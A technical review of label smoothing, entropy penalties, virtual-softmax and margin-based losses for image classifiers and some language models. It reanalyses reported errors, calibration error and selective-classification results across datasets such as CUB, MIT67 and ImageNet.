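With CUB and MIT67 included, there are 30 comparisons between a penalty and plain cross-entropy. The penalty does better in 24 and worse in 6, all of them with DenseNet-121. Yun and colleagues write that the baselines are "often worse" than plain cross-entropy, which overstates how often this happens, since it is one case in five.

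Virtual-softmax accounts for three of the six losses to plain cross-entropy, so its poor results with DenseNet-121 are not limited to indoor scenes. The loss on CIFAR-100 is the most certain, because the runs hardly varied (standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.04 points). It contrasts with the results of Chen and colleagues, who beat plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 at every network width they tried. The loss on TinyImageNet is larger but less certain. The three virtual-softmax runs have a standard deviation of 1.58 points, against 0.27 for plain cross-entropy, so a single bad run could explain much of the loss.

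None of the regularisers reduces performance on CUB or Stanford Dogs, the two datasets of look-alike animals. On Stanford Dogs, the entropy penalty improves performance by nearly the same amount on both networks. This fits Dubey and colleagues' finding that their penalty helps more on dog breeds than on a random mix of classes.

AdaCos, a fifth loss in the comparison, also works on the angles between features and class vectors. It had lower top-1 error than plain cross-entropy on all five datasets with both networks, including an error of 40.25% on MIT67 with DenseNet-121. Training on angles therefore does not have to reduce accuracy in the setting where virtual-softmax does worst.

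### Are the MIT67 losses larger than the noise?

The largest of the three losses on MIT67 is 1.87 points, or about 25 of the 1,340 test images. This loss is meaningful only if it is large compared with the variation in error from run to run.

The mean of three runs has a standard error equal to the standard deviation divided by √3. To get the standard error of the difference between two such means, one squares both standard errors, adds them and takes the square root. For virtual-softmax against plain cross-entropy with DenseNet-121, this gives

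√[(0.30² + 0.19²) / 3] = 0.205 points

and 1.87 is about nine times that. The table repeats the calculation for all six comparisons on MIT67. The last column is the p-value from Welch's t-test, which allows for the small number of runs. It is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two losses were equally accurate (all figures calculated here).

| Network | Loss | Change in error (points) | Standard error | Ratio | p-value |
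|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Virtual-softmax | +1.87 | 0.21 | 9.1 | 0.002 |
| DenseNet-121 | Entropy penalty | +1.69 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 0.15 |
| DenseNet-121 | Label smoothing | +0.45 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-18 | Virtual-softmax | −1.89 | 0.62 | 3.1 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 | Entropy penalty | −1.39 | 1.04 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Label smoothing | −0.35 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Only virtual-softmax shows a clear loss. The entropy penalty probably hurts DenseNet-121 on MIT67, but a difference of two standard errors is weak evidence with three runs per condition. Label smoothing makes no detectable difference on either network. By the same calculation, all six gains on CUB are at least three standard errors, and the virtual-softmax gains are more than twelve.

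The ratio of nine is approximate, because a standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate and the plain runs happened to give very similar results. When calculating a standard deviation, some software also divides by the number of runs by default, instead of by one less. If Yun and colleagues used that default, the ratio falls to about 7.4, which is still large.

These ratios also leave out the noise from the choice of test images. If exactly one of virtual-softmax and plain cross-entropy is right on a fifth of the images, this noise adds a standard error of about 1.2 points to the difference between a single pair of runs (calculated here), and averaging over seeds removes only part of it. The 1.87-point difference is less than twice that standard error. So virtual-softmax is worse on this test set, and probably worse on indoor scenes in general.

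### Top-5 error

With ResNet-18, all three methods lowered top-1 error on all five datasets. The same was not true of top-5 error, which Yun and colleagues report only for this network.

| Loss | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | CUB | Stanford Dogs | MIT67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 6.91 | 22.21 | 22.30 | 11.80 | 19.25 |
| Label smoothing | 7.18 | 20.74 | 22.40 | 13.41 | 19.53 |
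| Maximum-entropy penalty | 7.29 | 21.53 | 19.80 | 10.90 | 20.47 |
| Virtual-softmax | 8.54 | 24.15 | 13.16 | 8.64 | 19.10 |

On networks trained from scratch, the penalties have the higher error in 8 of 15 cases. Two of these differences, both for label smoothing, are well within the noise. On CUB, its error is 22.40% against 22.30%, a gap of about six photographs, and runs vary by several times as much. On MIT67, the gap is 0.28 points. The entropy penalty's error on MIT67 is 20.47% against 19.25%, a difference of about two standard errors. The other five differences, including all three on CIFAR-100, are roughly four standard errors or more (calculated here).

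On Stanford Dogs, label smoothing cut top-1 error from 36.29% to 35.30% but raised top-5 error from 11.80% to 13.41%. When the plain network's first guess was wrong, the right breed was among its next four guesses 67% of the time, compared with 62% for the network trained with label smoothing (both calculated here from the error rates).

Virtual-softmax has both the best and the worst results in the table. On CUB it cut top-5 error by about two fifths, so its advantage there is not limited to top-1 error. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet it had the highest top-5 error of the four methods, although its top-1 error was lower than that of plain cross-entropy. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on whether an application shows users a shortlist of candidates or needs a single answer.

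### Unreported penalty weights

Yun and colleagues chose the values of CS-KD's two hyperparameters from eight combinations, using top-1 error on what they call the validation set. CUB and MIT67 have no separate validation set, so tuning on the test images may have made CS-KD's results look slightly better than they should.

The paper does not report the ε or β used for the baselines. The code that Yun and colleagues released does not show them either, because its example commands cover only CS-KD. The omission matters most for the entropy penalty, because confidence on CUB depends steeply on β. The penalty's calibration error of about 50% on CUB suggests a large β, but that is a guess. A smaller β might have avoided the loss on MIT67 or reduced the gain on CUB.

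Virtual-softmax has no weight to set, so a poorly chosen weight can't explain its weak result. It could still have done worse because the learning-rate schedule suited the other losses better.

Like the teams behind the 2018 papers, the researchers were promoting their own method, so CS-KD's lead over the baselines deserves some suspicion. The comparison between the penalties and plain cross-entropy is less prone to this bias, because nobody on the team had a stake in plain cross-entropy winning. A badly chosen β would still make the entropy penalty look worse against every other method, including plain cross-entropy.

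### Later tests of label smoothing and the entropy penalty

Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) report the closest rerun in *Self-Knowledge Distillation via Dropout*. They trained ResNet-18 with the same learning rates, weight decay, batch size and number of epochs as the earlier experiments, and averaged three runs. The table compares their top-1 errors, converted from accuracies, with the earlier ones.

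| Loss | CUB, 2020 | CUB, 2022 | Stanford Dogs, 2020 | Stanford Dogs, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 46.00 | 46.2 | 36.29 | 36.2 |
| Label smoothing | 42.99 | 43.8 | 35.30 | 34.8 |
| CS-KD | 33.28 | 35.1 | 30.85 | 31.2 |

The order is the same on both datasets, and the gains are close in size. Label smoothing gained 2.4 points on CUB instead of 3.0. Lee and colleagues also combined it with their own method, which blanks out random features twice and trains the network to make the two resulting predictions agree. On CUB, adding label smoothing reduced that method's error from 33.4% to 32.4%. On CIFAR-100 and Stanford Dogs, it changed the error by 0.2 points or less, so label smoothing adds little when combined with another regulariser, except perhaps on CUB's bird images.

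Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, also started from random weights and ran each experiment five times. Label smoothing beat plain cross-entropy on the bird dataset with both a ResNet and a DenseNet. They fixed ε at 0.15 without tuning it, and the general pattern held when they repeated the tests at 0.1 and 0.3. They present their results as bar charts and cite the 2010 edition of the bird dataset, so the results are evidence for the direction of the effect but not its size.

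Zhang and Sabuncu compared label smoothing with self-distillation, in which a trained copy of the network supplies the soft labels. They adjusted the soft labels so that the labelled class kept about 0.85 of the probability on average under both methods, and self-distillation was still more accurate in every experiment. Soft labels that differ from image to image therefore seem to have an advantage over uniform ones, whatever the value of ε, so a poorly chosen ε may not fully explain why CS-KD beat label smoothing.

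The independent test of the entropy penalty used fine-tuned networks. In *Fair Comparison*, Gwilliam, Teuscher and colleagues (2021) studied how much results vary between identical training runs, and proposed no loss of their own. They fine-tuned ten ResNet-50s from ImageNet weights with each of three losses. On CUB, the average top-1 error was 18.54% with plain cross-entropy, 18.21% with label smoothing and 17.10% with the entropy penalty. On a car dataset, it was 10.11%, 9.74% and 9.04%, respectively (converted from accuracies).

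This is the same ranking as in the from-scratch comparison, and it comes from a team with no reason to prefer it. The entropy penalty therefore has the independent check that the newer fine-tuning papers did not provide. But the gain is 1.44 points, far below the 5.22 that Dubey and colleagues reported for the same kind of network. The plain ResNet-50s in the 2021 test also had a lower error than the penalised one in the 2018 paper, which adds to the doubts about the 2018 paper's plain baseline.

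Gwilliam and colleagues also found that accuracy for a given species varied less from run to run with the entropy penalty. Overall accuracy varied over a wider range with label smoothing than with plain cross-entropy. They recommend averaging more than five runs, because the best run of a worse method can beat the average of a better one. By that standard, the three seeds used for the MIT67 figures are too few.

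Label smoothing helped DenseNet-121 less than ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Zhou and colleagues also found smaller gains for deeper networks on that dataset, with 0.89 points for ResNet-18, 0.19 for ResNet-50 and 0.08 for ResNet-101. On ImageNet, however, ResNet-101 gained the most of the three, at 1.41 points, so depth alone does not predict how much label smoothing will help.

### How much the plain baseline moves

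Reruns of plain cross-entropy make the comparison harder to interpret than reruns of the penalties do. Several later papers on self-distillation report errors for a plain ResNet-18 on CUB, and these differ widely. *Extracting knowledge from features with multilevel abstraction* (2021) reports the highest error. *MixSKD* (2022) reports a lower error than the 2020 comparison, and *AI-KD* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2022) reports the lowest. The table lists the top-1 errors, converted from accuracies where necessary.

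| Source | Network | CUB | MIT67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Extracting knowledge from features with multilevel abstraction* | ResNet-18 | 50.09 | not tested |
| Lee and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 46.2 | not tested |
| Yun and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 46.00 | 44.75 |
| *MixSKD* | ResNet-18 | 42.52 | 42.19 |
| Kim and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 36.65 | 39.90 |
| Yun and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | 42.30 | 41.79 |
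| Kim and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | 34.69 | 37.59 |

The reported error of a plain ResNet-18 on CUB varies by more than 13 points, which is more than any of the three penalties reduced it. Kim and colleagues also trained from scratch, but for 300 epochs instead of 200 and with five times the weight decay. On CUB, their plain ResNet-18 beats the 2020 networks trained with label smoothing or the entropy penalty, and comes within two points of the one trained with virtual-softmax. On MIT67, their plain networks beat every network of the same architecture in the 2020 table, including those trained with CS-KD.

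This suggests that the 2020 recipe under-regularised the networks, so almost any additional regulariser would have helped on CUB. Zhang and Sabuncu found direct evidence of such an overlap between regularisers on CIFAR-100. When they raised the weight decay, the plain network improved and the extra gain from self-distillation became much smaller. Kim and colleagues did not run the penalties under the better recipe, so the penalties may still help there, though probably less. A method that barely helped under the weaker recipe could even start to hurt.

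CS-KD is a case in point. Kim and colleagues reran it with its published settings:

| Loss | CUB, ResNet-18 | CUB, DenseNet-121 | MIT67, ResNet-18 | MIT67, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 36.65 | 34.69 | 39.90 | 37.59 |
| CS-KD | 33.93 | 30.93 | 41.42 | 41.02 |

CS-KD's lead on CUB with ResNet-18 shrank from 12.72 points to 2.72. On MIT67, where it had been the best method in 2020, it now lost to plain cross-entropy on both networks, by more than four standard errors each time (calculated here). The plain baseline had improved, while CS-KD's error rates all stayed within about a point of the original ones. CS-KD's settings suited the old training recipe, so it might recover some ground with new ones, just as the untuned baselines of 2020 might have done better with tuning.

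In the same experiments, two other methods that train on soft labels did lower the error on MIT67. One takes its soft labels from a trained copy of the network, and the other takes them from the network's predictions in the previous epoch. Soft labels in general are therefore not the problem on indoor scenes.

*MixSKD* reverses another result from the 2020 comparison. With ResNet-18, DDGSD, which makes the predictions for two distorted versions of an image agree, beat plain cross-entropy by 4.83 points on CUB and 3.58 on MIT67 in 2020, but lost by 0.59 and 1.35 in the rerun. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, still beat cross-entropy on both datasets in the rerun. Its gain on CUB was 8.91 points in 2020 and 8.05 in the rerun, but its gain on MIT67 fell from 3.08 to 1.02 (calculated here). When the training recipe changes, large gains on CUB tend to remain positive,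 while differences of a few points on MIT67 often shrink or reverse.

None of these later papers reruns label smoothing, the entropy penalty or virtual-softmax on MIT67. *Convolutional Fine-Grained Classification with Self-Supervised Target Relation Regularization* (2022) tests its own method on an MIT scene dataset, but compares it directly with label smoothing on birds, cars and aircraft. The DenseNet-121 losses therefore still come from three runs per method by one team. Kim and colleagues' plain DenseNet-121 runs on MIT67 had a standard deviation of 0.62 points, about three times the 0.19 in the 2020 comparison. With the larger figure, the loss from virtual-softmax would be 4.7 standard errors instead of nine, and the loss from the entropy penalty would be 2.0 (calculated here).

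## What the penalties do to calibration and to the ranking of confidence

All three penalties lowered ResNet-18's top-1 error on all five datasets that Yun and colleagues tested. Label smoothing and virtual-softmax also lowered ECE on all five, but the entropy penalty raised it to between two and four times its value under plain cross-entropy. The table gives top-1 error and ECE for the two benchmarks, both in per cent.

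| Loss | CUB, error | CUB, ECE | MIT67, error | MIT67, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 46.00 | 18.39 ± 0.76 | 44.75 | 17.99 ± 0.72 |
| Label smoothing | 42.99 | 15.70 ± 0.81 | 44.40 | 8.79 ± 2.47 |
| Virtual-softmax | 35.03 | 11.68 ± 0.66 | 42.86 | 11.21 ± 1.00 |
| Maximum-entropy penalty | 39.86 | 50.52 ± 1.20 | 43.36 | 42.41 ± 1.74 |

Only the entropy penalty both improves accuracy and worsens calibration here. Every case in which a penalty raised top-1 error involved DenseNet-121, and Yun and colleagues give no ECE for that network, so we can't tell from their results whether calibration improved where accuracy fell.

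The gap in ECE between label smoothing and virtual-softmax on MIT67 is too small to rank them. With 1,340 test images spread over 20 bins, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an ECE of around 3% from chance alone (a rough calculation made for this report). Virtual-softmax has a clearly lower ECE than label smoothing on CUB, and a lower ECE than CS-KD on every dataset except CIFAR-100. The CS-KD paper discusses calibration mainly through CIFAR-100, where CS-KD has an ECE of 5.17% and virtual-softmax 8.02%. On CUB, CS-KD has 15.44% and virtual-softmax 11.68%.

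ECE can fall because a network becomes less confident, or because it becomes more accurate while its confidence stays the same. If all the miscalibration is overconfidence, which is a guess for the two penalised networks, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On CUB that gives 72.4% for plain cross-entropy, 72.7% for label smoothing and 76.7% for virtual-softmax (calculated here). If so, neither method lowered average confidence on CUB, and ECE improved only because accuracy rose. This would fit the way virtual-softmax works, since it allows high confidence once an image's features line up with the class vector. On MIT67, where accuracy barely changed, the same calculation gives 73.2%, 64.4% and 68.4%, so both methods did lower confidence there.

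### An ECE of 50% from too little confidence

For the entropy penalty, the direction of the miscalibration matters a great deal, and it can mostly be worked out from the accuracy and the ECE. The network classified 60.14% of the CUB test images correctly, with an ECE of 50.52%. Its average confidence can differ from its accuracy by at most the ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average but not in the ECE. Its average confidence was therefore at least 60.14 − 50.52 = 9.62%.

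Overconfidence can contribute at most the top-1 error to the ECE, because confidence within a bin can exceed the share of correct predictions by no more than the share of wrong ones. On CIFAR-100 the error is 22.72% and the ECE is 56.41%, so at least 33.7 points of the ECE must come from underconfidence. On CUB the minimum is 10.7 points. On MIT67 the error is slightly larger than the ECE, so the bound doesn't rule out overconfidence, but the network is probably underconfident there too, since the same penalty made it underconfident on the other four datasets.

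The next table shows what the average confidence would be if all the miscalibration were underconfidence, alongside the ideal training confidence for β = 1 from earlier. Both are percentages calculated for this report.

| Dataset | Top-1 error | ECE | Implied average confidence | Ideal at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 22.72 | 56.41 | 20.9 | 28 |
| TinyImageNet | 41.77 | 42.68 | 15.6 | 24 |
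| Stanford Dogs | 32.41 | 51.53 | 16.1 | 27 |
| CUB | 39.86 | 50.52 | 9.6 | 24 |
| MIT67 | 43.36 | 42.41 | 14.2 | 30 |

The implied confidence is below the ideal in every case. One would expect this on test images if β was about 1, because a network is usually less sure of images it hasn't trained on. A larger β would also fit these results.

Dubey and colleagues measured an average confidence of 0.34 for GoogLeNet on CUB with β = 1, down from 0.77. This is above the ideal of 0.24, whereas the from-scratch ResNet probably ended up below it. The theory predicts only the rough size of the effect. Dubey and colleagues don't specify whether they averaged over training or test images.

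If the 0.34 refers to test images, the network that produced it classified about three quarters of them correctly. Dubey and colleagues present the flatter predictions as the intended result of the method, which may well be right as far as accuracy is concerned. But anyone who took the predicted probabilities literally would be badly misled about how often the network is correct.

Underconfidence of this kind should be easy to correct. If every CUB prediction gave one class a probability of 9.6% and divided the rest equally among the other 199, dividing the logits by a temperature of about 0.54 would raise the confidence to 60% (calculated here). Real predictions vary more, so some error would remain, but a network's confidence may still be useful even when its ECE is 50%.

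### AdaCos and the missing scale

In the same table, AdaCos, the angle-based loss, has an ECE of 63.39% on CUB, with a standard deviation of only 0.06 points. Its top-1 error is 35.47%, so its average confidence could be as low as 1.14%, close to the 0.5% that uniform guessing among 200 species would give.

The likely explanation is a detail of the evaluation code. AdaCos computes the cosine of the angle between an image's features and each class vector, then multiplies the cosines by a scale before the softmax. Cosines lie between −1 and 1. Without the scale, the most extreme case is a cosine of 1 for one class and −1 for the other 199, and the softmax turns that into

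e / (e + 199/e) = 0.036

No prediction could then have a confidence above 3.6%. A more typical image, with a cosine of 0.8 for its own class and 0 for the rest, would get 1.1%, almost exactly the implied confidence. On the other four datasets, the implied confidence is also below the highest possible confidence, for example 3.3% against 10.1% on MIT67 (all calculated here).

Judging from these numbers, Yun and colleagues appear to have fed unscaled cosines to the softmax, though their paper doesn't report this. If so, the AdaCos calibration figures result from leaving out the scale factor, and restoring it would leave the top-1 error unchanged. This possibility is a good reason to convert any very large ECE into an average confidence before drawing conclusions about the training method.

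### The weight decides the calibration

Liu and colleagues also tested the entropy penalty on CUB, using β = 0.1 and a ResNet-101 that started from ImageNet weights. They found an ECE of 5.55%, against 6.75% for plain cross-entropy. With β at 0.1, the penalty hardly restrains a network with 200 classes, and top-1 error fell by only 0.42 points. The same method can thus have an ECE of 5.55% or 50.52% on the same dataset. The two experiments also used different networks and starting weights, but those differences don't come close to explaining a factor of nine.

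Dubey and colleagues got large accuracy gains from the entropy penalty with β of 0.8 or more, where the ideal confidence is below 0.3. In the available evidence, no large gain on CUB comes with well-calibrated raw probabilities.

Label smoothing responds to its weight more gently, but it does respond. Liu and colleagues varied ε for a ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet (errors converted from accuracies):

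| ε | Top-1 error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.98 | 3.73 |
| 0.05 | 34.22 | 3.17 |
| 0.1 | 34.98 | 6.53 |
| 0.2 | 34.61 | 12.05 |
| 0.3 | 34.40 | 18.04 |

The error varies by at most 0.8 points while the ECE grows almost sixfold, so somebody who tuned ε for accuracy alone would not notice that calibration had worsened. At ε = 0.3 the network is right 65.6% of the time, but its average confidence could be as low as 47.6% (calculated here).

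The usual ε of 0.1 made calibration worse in this experiment, but on TinyImageNet label smoothing gave Yun and colleagues their lowest ECE on any dataset, 2.67%. Their plain network started with an ECE of 14.08%. Liu and colleagues' started at 3.73%, so it had less overconfidence to correct and needed less smoothing.

When test error is high, smoothing can leave a network overconfident instead. The smoothed network trained from scratch on CUB was right 57% of the time. A target confidence of about 0.90, as with ε = 0.1, still allows considerable overconfidence at that accuracy, which may be why smoothing lowered the ECE by less than three points.

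### Margin-based label smoothing

Liu and colleagues argue that the shape of these penalties is a problem, as well as their weight. They analyse the logit gaps, which are the differences between the highest logit and each of the others. These gaps are all zero only when the prediction is uniform.

For label smoothing they relate the average gap to KL(u‖p). The logarithm of the summed exponentials lies between the highest logit and that logit plus ln K. Substituting this into the formula for the divergence gives

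KL(u‖p) ≤ average gap ≤ KL(u‖p) + ln K

For the logits 10, 5 and 0, the gaps are 0, 5 and 10, with an average of 5. The divergence is 3.908, so the bounds on the average gap are 3.908 and 5.007 (calculated here). Penalising the divergence is therefore close to penalising the average gap in direct proportion to its size. Such a penalty would push a gap down with the same force whether it is huge or modest, and would stop only at a uniform prediction.

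Liu and colleagues extend the argument to the entropy penalty and to focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. Like label smoothing, both have their minimum at equal logits. But the entropy penalty's pull towards that point is not constant, because it fades when the network is nearly certain. None of these losses takes a network to the uniform prediction, since cross-entropy pulls the other way. Liu and colleagues accept this, and claim only that a permanent pull towards an uninformative answer may keep training from reaching the best compromise between accuracy and calibration.

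Their remedy is to leave small gaps alone. They choose a margin m and penalise only the part of a gap beyond it:

loss = −ln p_y + λ Σ max(0, z_max − z_k − m)

With a margin m of 6, the logits 10, 5 and 0 incur a penalty only for gull, whose logit is 10 below the top, 4 more than the margin allows. The wren logit is 5 below the top, which is within the margin. Setting m to zero gives a penalty very close to label smoothing.

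The printed formula sums the excess over all classes. With 200 classes, λ = 0.05 and no margin (m = 0), that sum would outweigh the cross-entropy loss and flatten every prediction (this report's calculation). Liu and colleagues' networks with m = 0 behaved much like networks trained with ordinary label smoothing, so their code presumably averages over the classes.

The CUB experiments used m = 10 and λ = 0.1. With these settings, a training image can reach a confidence of 0.991 before the margin penalty starts, whereas the ideal confidence under the paper's label smoothing, with ε = 0.05, is 0.950 (calculated here). The table gives the results for a fine-tuned ResNet-101, with errors converted from accuracies. The last two columns show the temperature fitted after training and the ECE after temperature scaling, where reported.

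| Loss | Top-1 error | ECE | Temperature | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 26.91 | 6.75 | 1.2 | 2.00 |
| Entropy penalty, β = 0.1 | 26.49 | 5.55 | not reported | not reported |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 | 25.49 | 5.16 | 0.9 | 3.05 |
| Focal loss | 27.13 | 8.41 | 0.8 | 2.45 |
| Margin-based, m = 0 | 26.08 | 5.11 | not reported | not reported |
| Margin-based, m = 10 | 25.44 | 2.78 | 1.2 | 1.72 |

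Before temperature scaling, the margin version has half the ECE of label smoothing at nearly the same error. The fitted temperatures may explain the difference. Plain cross-entropy needed a temperature above 1, so it was overconfident. Label smoothing needed one below 1, so even a mild ε had made this network underconfident. The margin version remained slightly overconfident.

Liu and colleagues took the margin from TinyImageNet, because CUB has no validation set. That was a fair way to choose it.

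### Does temperature scaling make the penalties unnecessary?

On CUB, cross-entropy with temperature scaling has an ECE of 2.00%, lower than every unscaled loss in the table, including the margin method. It also beats the unscaled margin method on a collection of newsgroup posts (3.01% against 5.40%). These results contradict Liu and colleagues' claim that their unscaled method beats scaled cross-entropy in all cases, though it does on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

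After temperature scaling, the label-smoothed network is worse calibrated than the plain one. Its calibration error is 3.05% on CUB, a point higher than the plain network's, and 3.69% against 3.01% on the newsgroup posts. A smoothed network can therefore look better calibrated straight after training and yet be a worse starting point for correction. One possible reason is that smoothing squeezes confident predictions into a narrow band, which leaves less variation for a single temperature to adjust.

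The scaled margin method has the lowest ECE, 1.72%, but its lead of 0.28 points over scaled cross-entropy means little. With this many test images and 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of roughly 1% by chance (calculated here). It is unclear which images Liu and colleagues used to fit the temperatures for CUB. If they used the test images, all the scaled figures are a little too low, though fitting only one number limits the effect.

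Bahavan and colleagues compare more methods on general photographs. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE of plain cross-entropy from 13.59% to 2.93% with a ResNet-50 and from 12.94% to 3.06% with a ResNet-101. None of the fifteen training losses did as well on that dataset, and label smoothing reached 5.42% and 6.08%. The order is less clear on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, where label smoothing beat temperature scaling in three of four cases, twice by less than 0.1 points, and margin-based smoothing beat temperature scaling in all four.

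Müller, Kornblith and Hinton reported in 2019 that label smoothing improves calibration as well as accuracy, and this still holds for overconfident networks. But it isn't a reason to use smoothing if a step that takes less compute improves calibration as much. For calibration alone, on images like those the network trained on, the case for any of the three penalties is weak.

A better reason to use a penalty is that it may lower the error, which temperature scaling cannot do, and the two can be combined. Another is that temperature scaling needs labelled images that the network hasn't seen, and with about 30 training images per bird species, setting some aside leaves even fewer to train on. Both Liu and colleagues and Bahavan and colleagues also cite evidence that temperature scaling works poorly when test images differ in kind from the images used to fit it. Training-time methods would have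 a real advantage if they worked better in that setting, but Liu and colleagues point out that nobody had properly tested label smoothing or their own method there.

Temperature scaling could help most with the entropy penalty at a large β. The penalty gives sizeable accuracy gains on birds but terrible raw probabilities, which a temperature below 1 might fix. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of their scaling results.

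### Fine-grained images in 2026

The margin's advantage did not hold in a second test on birds. Bahavan and colleagues also measured ECE for their fine-tuned ResNet-101 and vision transformer, on both CUB and aircraft. The table gives ECE in per cent, with their own method, applied to label smoothing, in the last row.

| Loss | CUB, ResNet-101 (Liu and colleagues) | CUB, ResNet-101 | CUB, transformer | Aircraft, ResNet-101 | Aircraft, transformer |
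|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 6.75 | 12.12 | 26.90 | 4.79 | 25.62 |
| Label smoothing | 5.16 | 3.51 | 5.36 | 3.01 | 20.53 |
| Margin-based | 2.78 | 5.62 | 12.40 | 2.47 | 21.89 |
| Adaptive label smoothing | not tested | 3.62 | 2.85 | 1.53 | 12.38 |

On CUB, ordinary label smoothing now beats the margin version with both networks. This may be because Bahavan and colleagues gave the margin penalty half the weight (λ = 0.05) and their plain ResNet was almost twice as miscalibrated to begin with. A more overconfident network would benefit more from the stronger pull of ordinary smoothing. With one run per method, part of the reversal may also be luck.

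The plain transformer run on CUB is doubtful, so the transformer's aircraft results are more informative. With label smoothing, it still had an ECE of 20.53% on aircraft, at 69% accuracy. Smoothing with ε = 0.05 sets the ideal training confidence at 0.95, so a network can reach that target on the training images and still be far too confident on new ones.

Their adaptive method is designed to set ε separately for each image. It sums the absolute values of the entries in the image's feature vector and compares the total with a running average over recent training images. Long feature vectors tend to go with high confidence. A small auxiliary network then uses the logits to classify the prediction as overconfident or underconfident. A long vector raises ε in the overconfident case and lowers it in the underconfident case. ε always stays between zero and twice its base value.

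This helped a lot with the transformers and on aircraft, but not with the ResNet on CUB, where plain label smoothing was slightly better. An adjustable ε is attractive because of the direction of the errors. Bahavan and colleagues split ECE into overconfident and underconfident parts on the general datasets. Under plain cross-entropy, nearly all of it was overconfidence. Label smoothing and the margin method reduced the overconfident part but increased the underconfident one. For the margin method on CIFAR-100, the two parts were 2.62 and 2.38 points, and no single temperature can correct both.

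### Language models

Label smoothing has found a newer use in fine-tuning language models to follow instructions, which tends to make them overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* compares models fine-tuned with ε = 0.1 and without smoothing. These are some of the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (errors converted from accuracies, ECE as a percentage):

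| Model | Error, plain | Error, smoothed | ECE, plain | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.0 | 39.7 | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 34.9 | 35.4 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 46.7 | 46.9 | 34.1 | 2.0 |

Smoothing lowered the ECE for all three models, with each of three fine-tuning datasets and on each of three tests. (Two different models have identical figures on one test, so one entry is probably a copying error.) Accuracy barely changed, so the effect on calibration is clearer here than in any of the results on birds or indoor scenes.

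Smoothing helped less in small models with large vocabularies. In the LLaMA3 family, it clearly helped the 8-billion-parameter model but helped the 3-billion and 1-billion models much less. The paper attributes this to a lower bound on entropy. If the final feature vector has few entries of limited size, the logits can't spread far apart, and with a huge vocabulary even the sharpest possible prediction leaves some probability on a great many tokens. These models can't become very confident, so smoothing has little overconfidence to remove. The reasoning resembles Dubey and colleagues' theorem, which also bounds entropy through the lengths of the feature and class vectors.

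Gemma2-2B fits this pattern less well, because it is small and has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, yet it gained the most. The paper attributes this to a step in the model that caps the size of the logits, which it says allows lower entropy. But by the paper's own formula, smaller logits raise the minimum entropy, so the cap should have had the opposite effect, which makes the explanation less convincing than the measurements.

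### Answering only when confident

A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Many uses instead need wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones. In selective classification, a medical classifier might answer the cases it is most confident about and pass the rest to a doctor. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers, and risk is its error rate on those cases, which should fall as coverage is lowered.

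A classifier's calibration doesn't determine how well it ranks predictions by confidence. Xia and colleagues point out that raising every confidence to the thousandth power would ruin the calibration without changing the ranking.

One study tested how label smoothing affects the ranking of confidence. It trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet from scratch, and a third network to label every pixel in street scenes. Only ε, the smoothing strength, changed between runs. The training recipes were simple and left out methods such as mixup that also soften the labels, so any difference should come from smoothing.

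At full coverage, label smoothing slightly lowered error. As coverage fell, this advantage reversed, and the harm grew with ε. With error limited to 1% on ImageNet, the plain ResNet could still answer a useful share of cases, while the smoothed networks could answer almost none.

The effect was worse on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues mixed the 40,000 ImageNet test photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and, for each network, accepted only the 10% of images with the highest confidence. The table gives the percentage of accepted images that were misclassified. The two combined columns were calculated here from the reported counts.

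| ε | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, sketches | ResNet-50, combined | Transformer, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 17.8 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 24.1 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 27.4 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

With the usual ε of 0.1, the ResNet made nearly three times as many mistakes among its most confident answers. More of those answers were for sketches (1,666 instead of 1,148), although the network was much less accurate on sketches than on photographs. Bahavan and colleagues found that networks trained with label smoothing, with or without a margin, were also worse than plain ones at telling familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones.

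Many published ImageNet models are accurate but surprisingly poor at selective classification. Xia and colleagues checked the training recipes and found label smoothing in many of them, so it is plausibly part of the cause.

### Why smoothing scrambles the ranking

Xia and colleagues argue that label smoothing can change the ranking of confidence because no network fits all images equally well. Smoothing shrinks every target towards the uniform distribution by the same proportion, but this keeps a more certain class ahead of a less certain one only for images that the network has fitted well.

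Their argument uses the gradient that label smoothing adds to plain cross-entropy, which depends on the label and not on the prediction. For images of a given kind, let P_error be the probability that the network's top class is wrong. On average, smoothing then adds a downward push on the top logit of

ε(1 − P_error) − ε/K

Label smoothing pushes the top logit down most when the network is almost certainly right and least when it is probably wrong. For example, suppose the network has a confidence of 0.90 on two kinds of ImageNet photograph, but its top class is right 95% of the time for the first kind and 60% for the second. With ε = 0.1, the downward push is 0.095 for the first kind and 0.060 for the second (calculated here), so the more reliable predictions lose more confidence.

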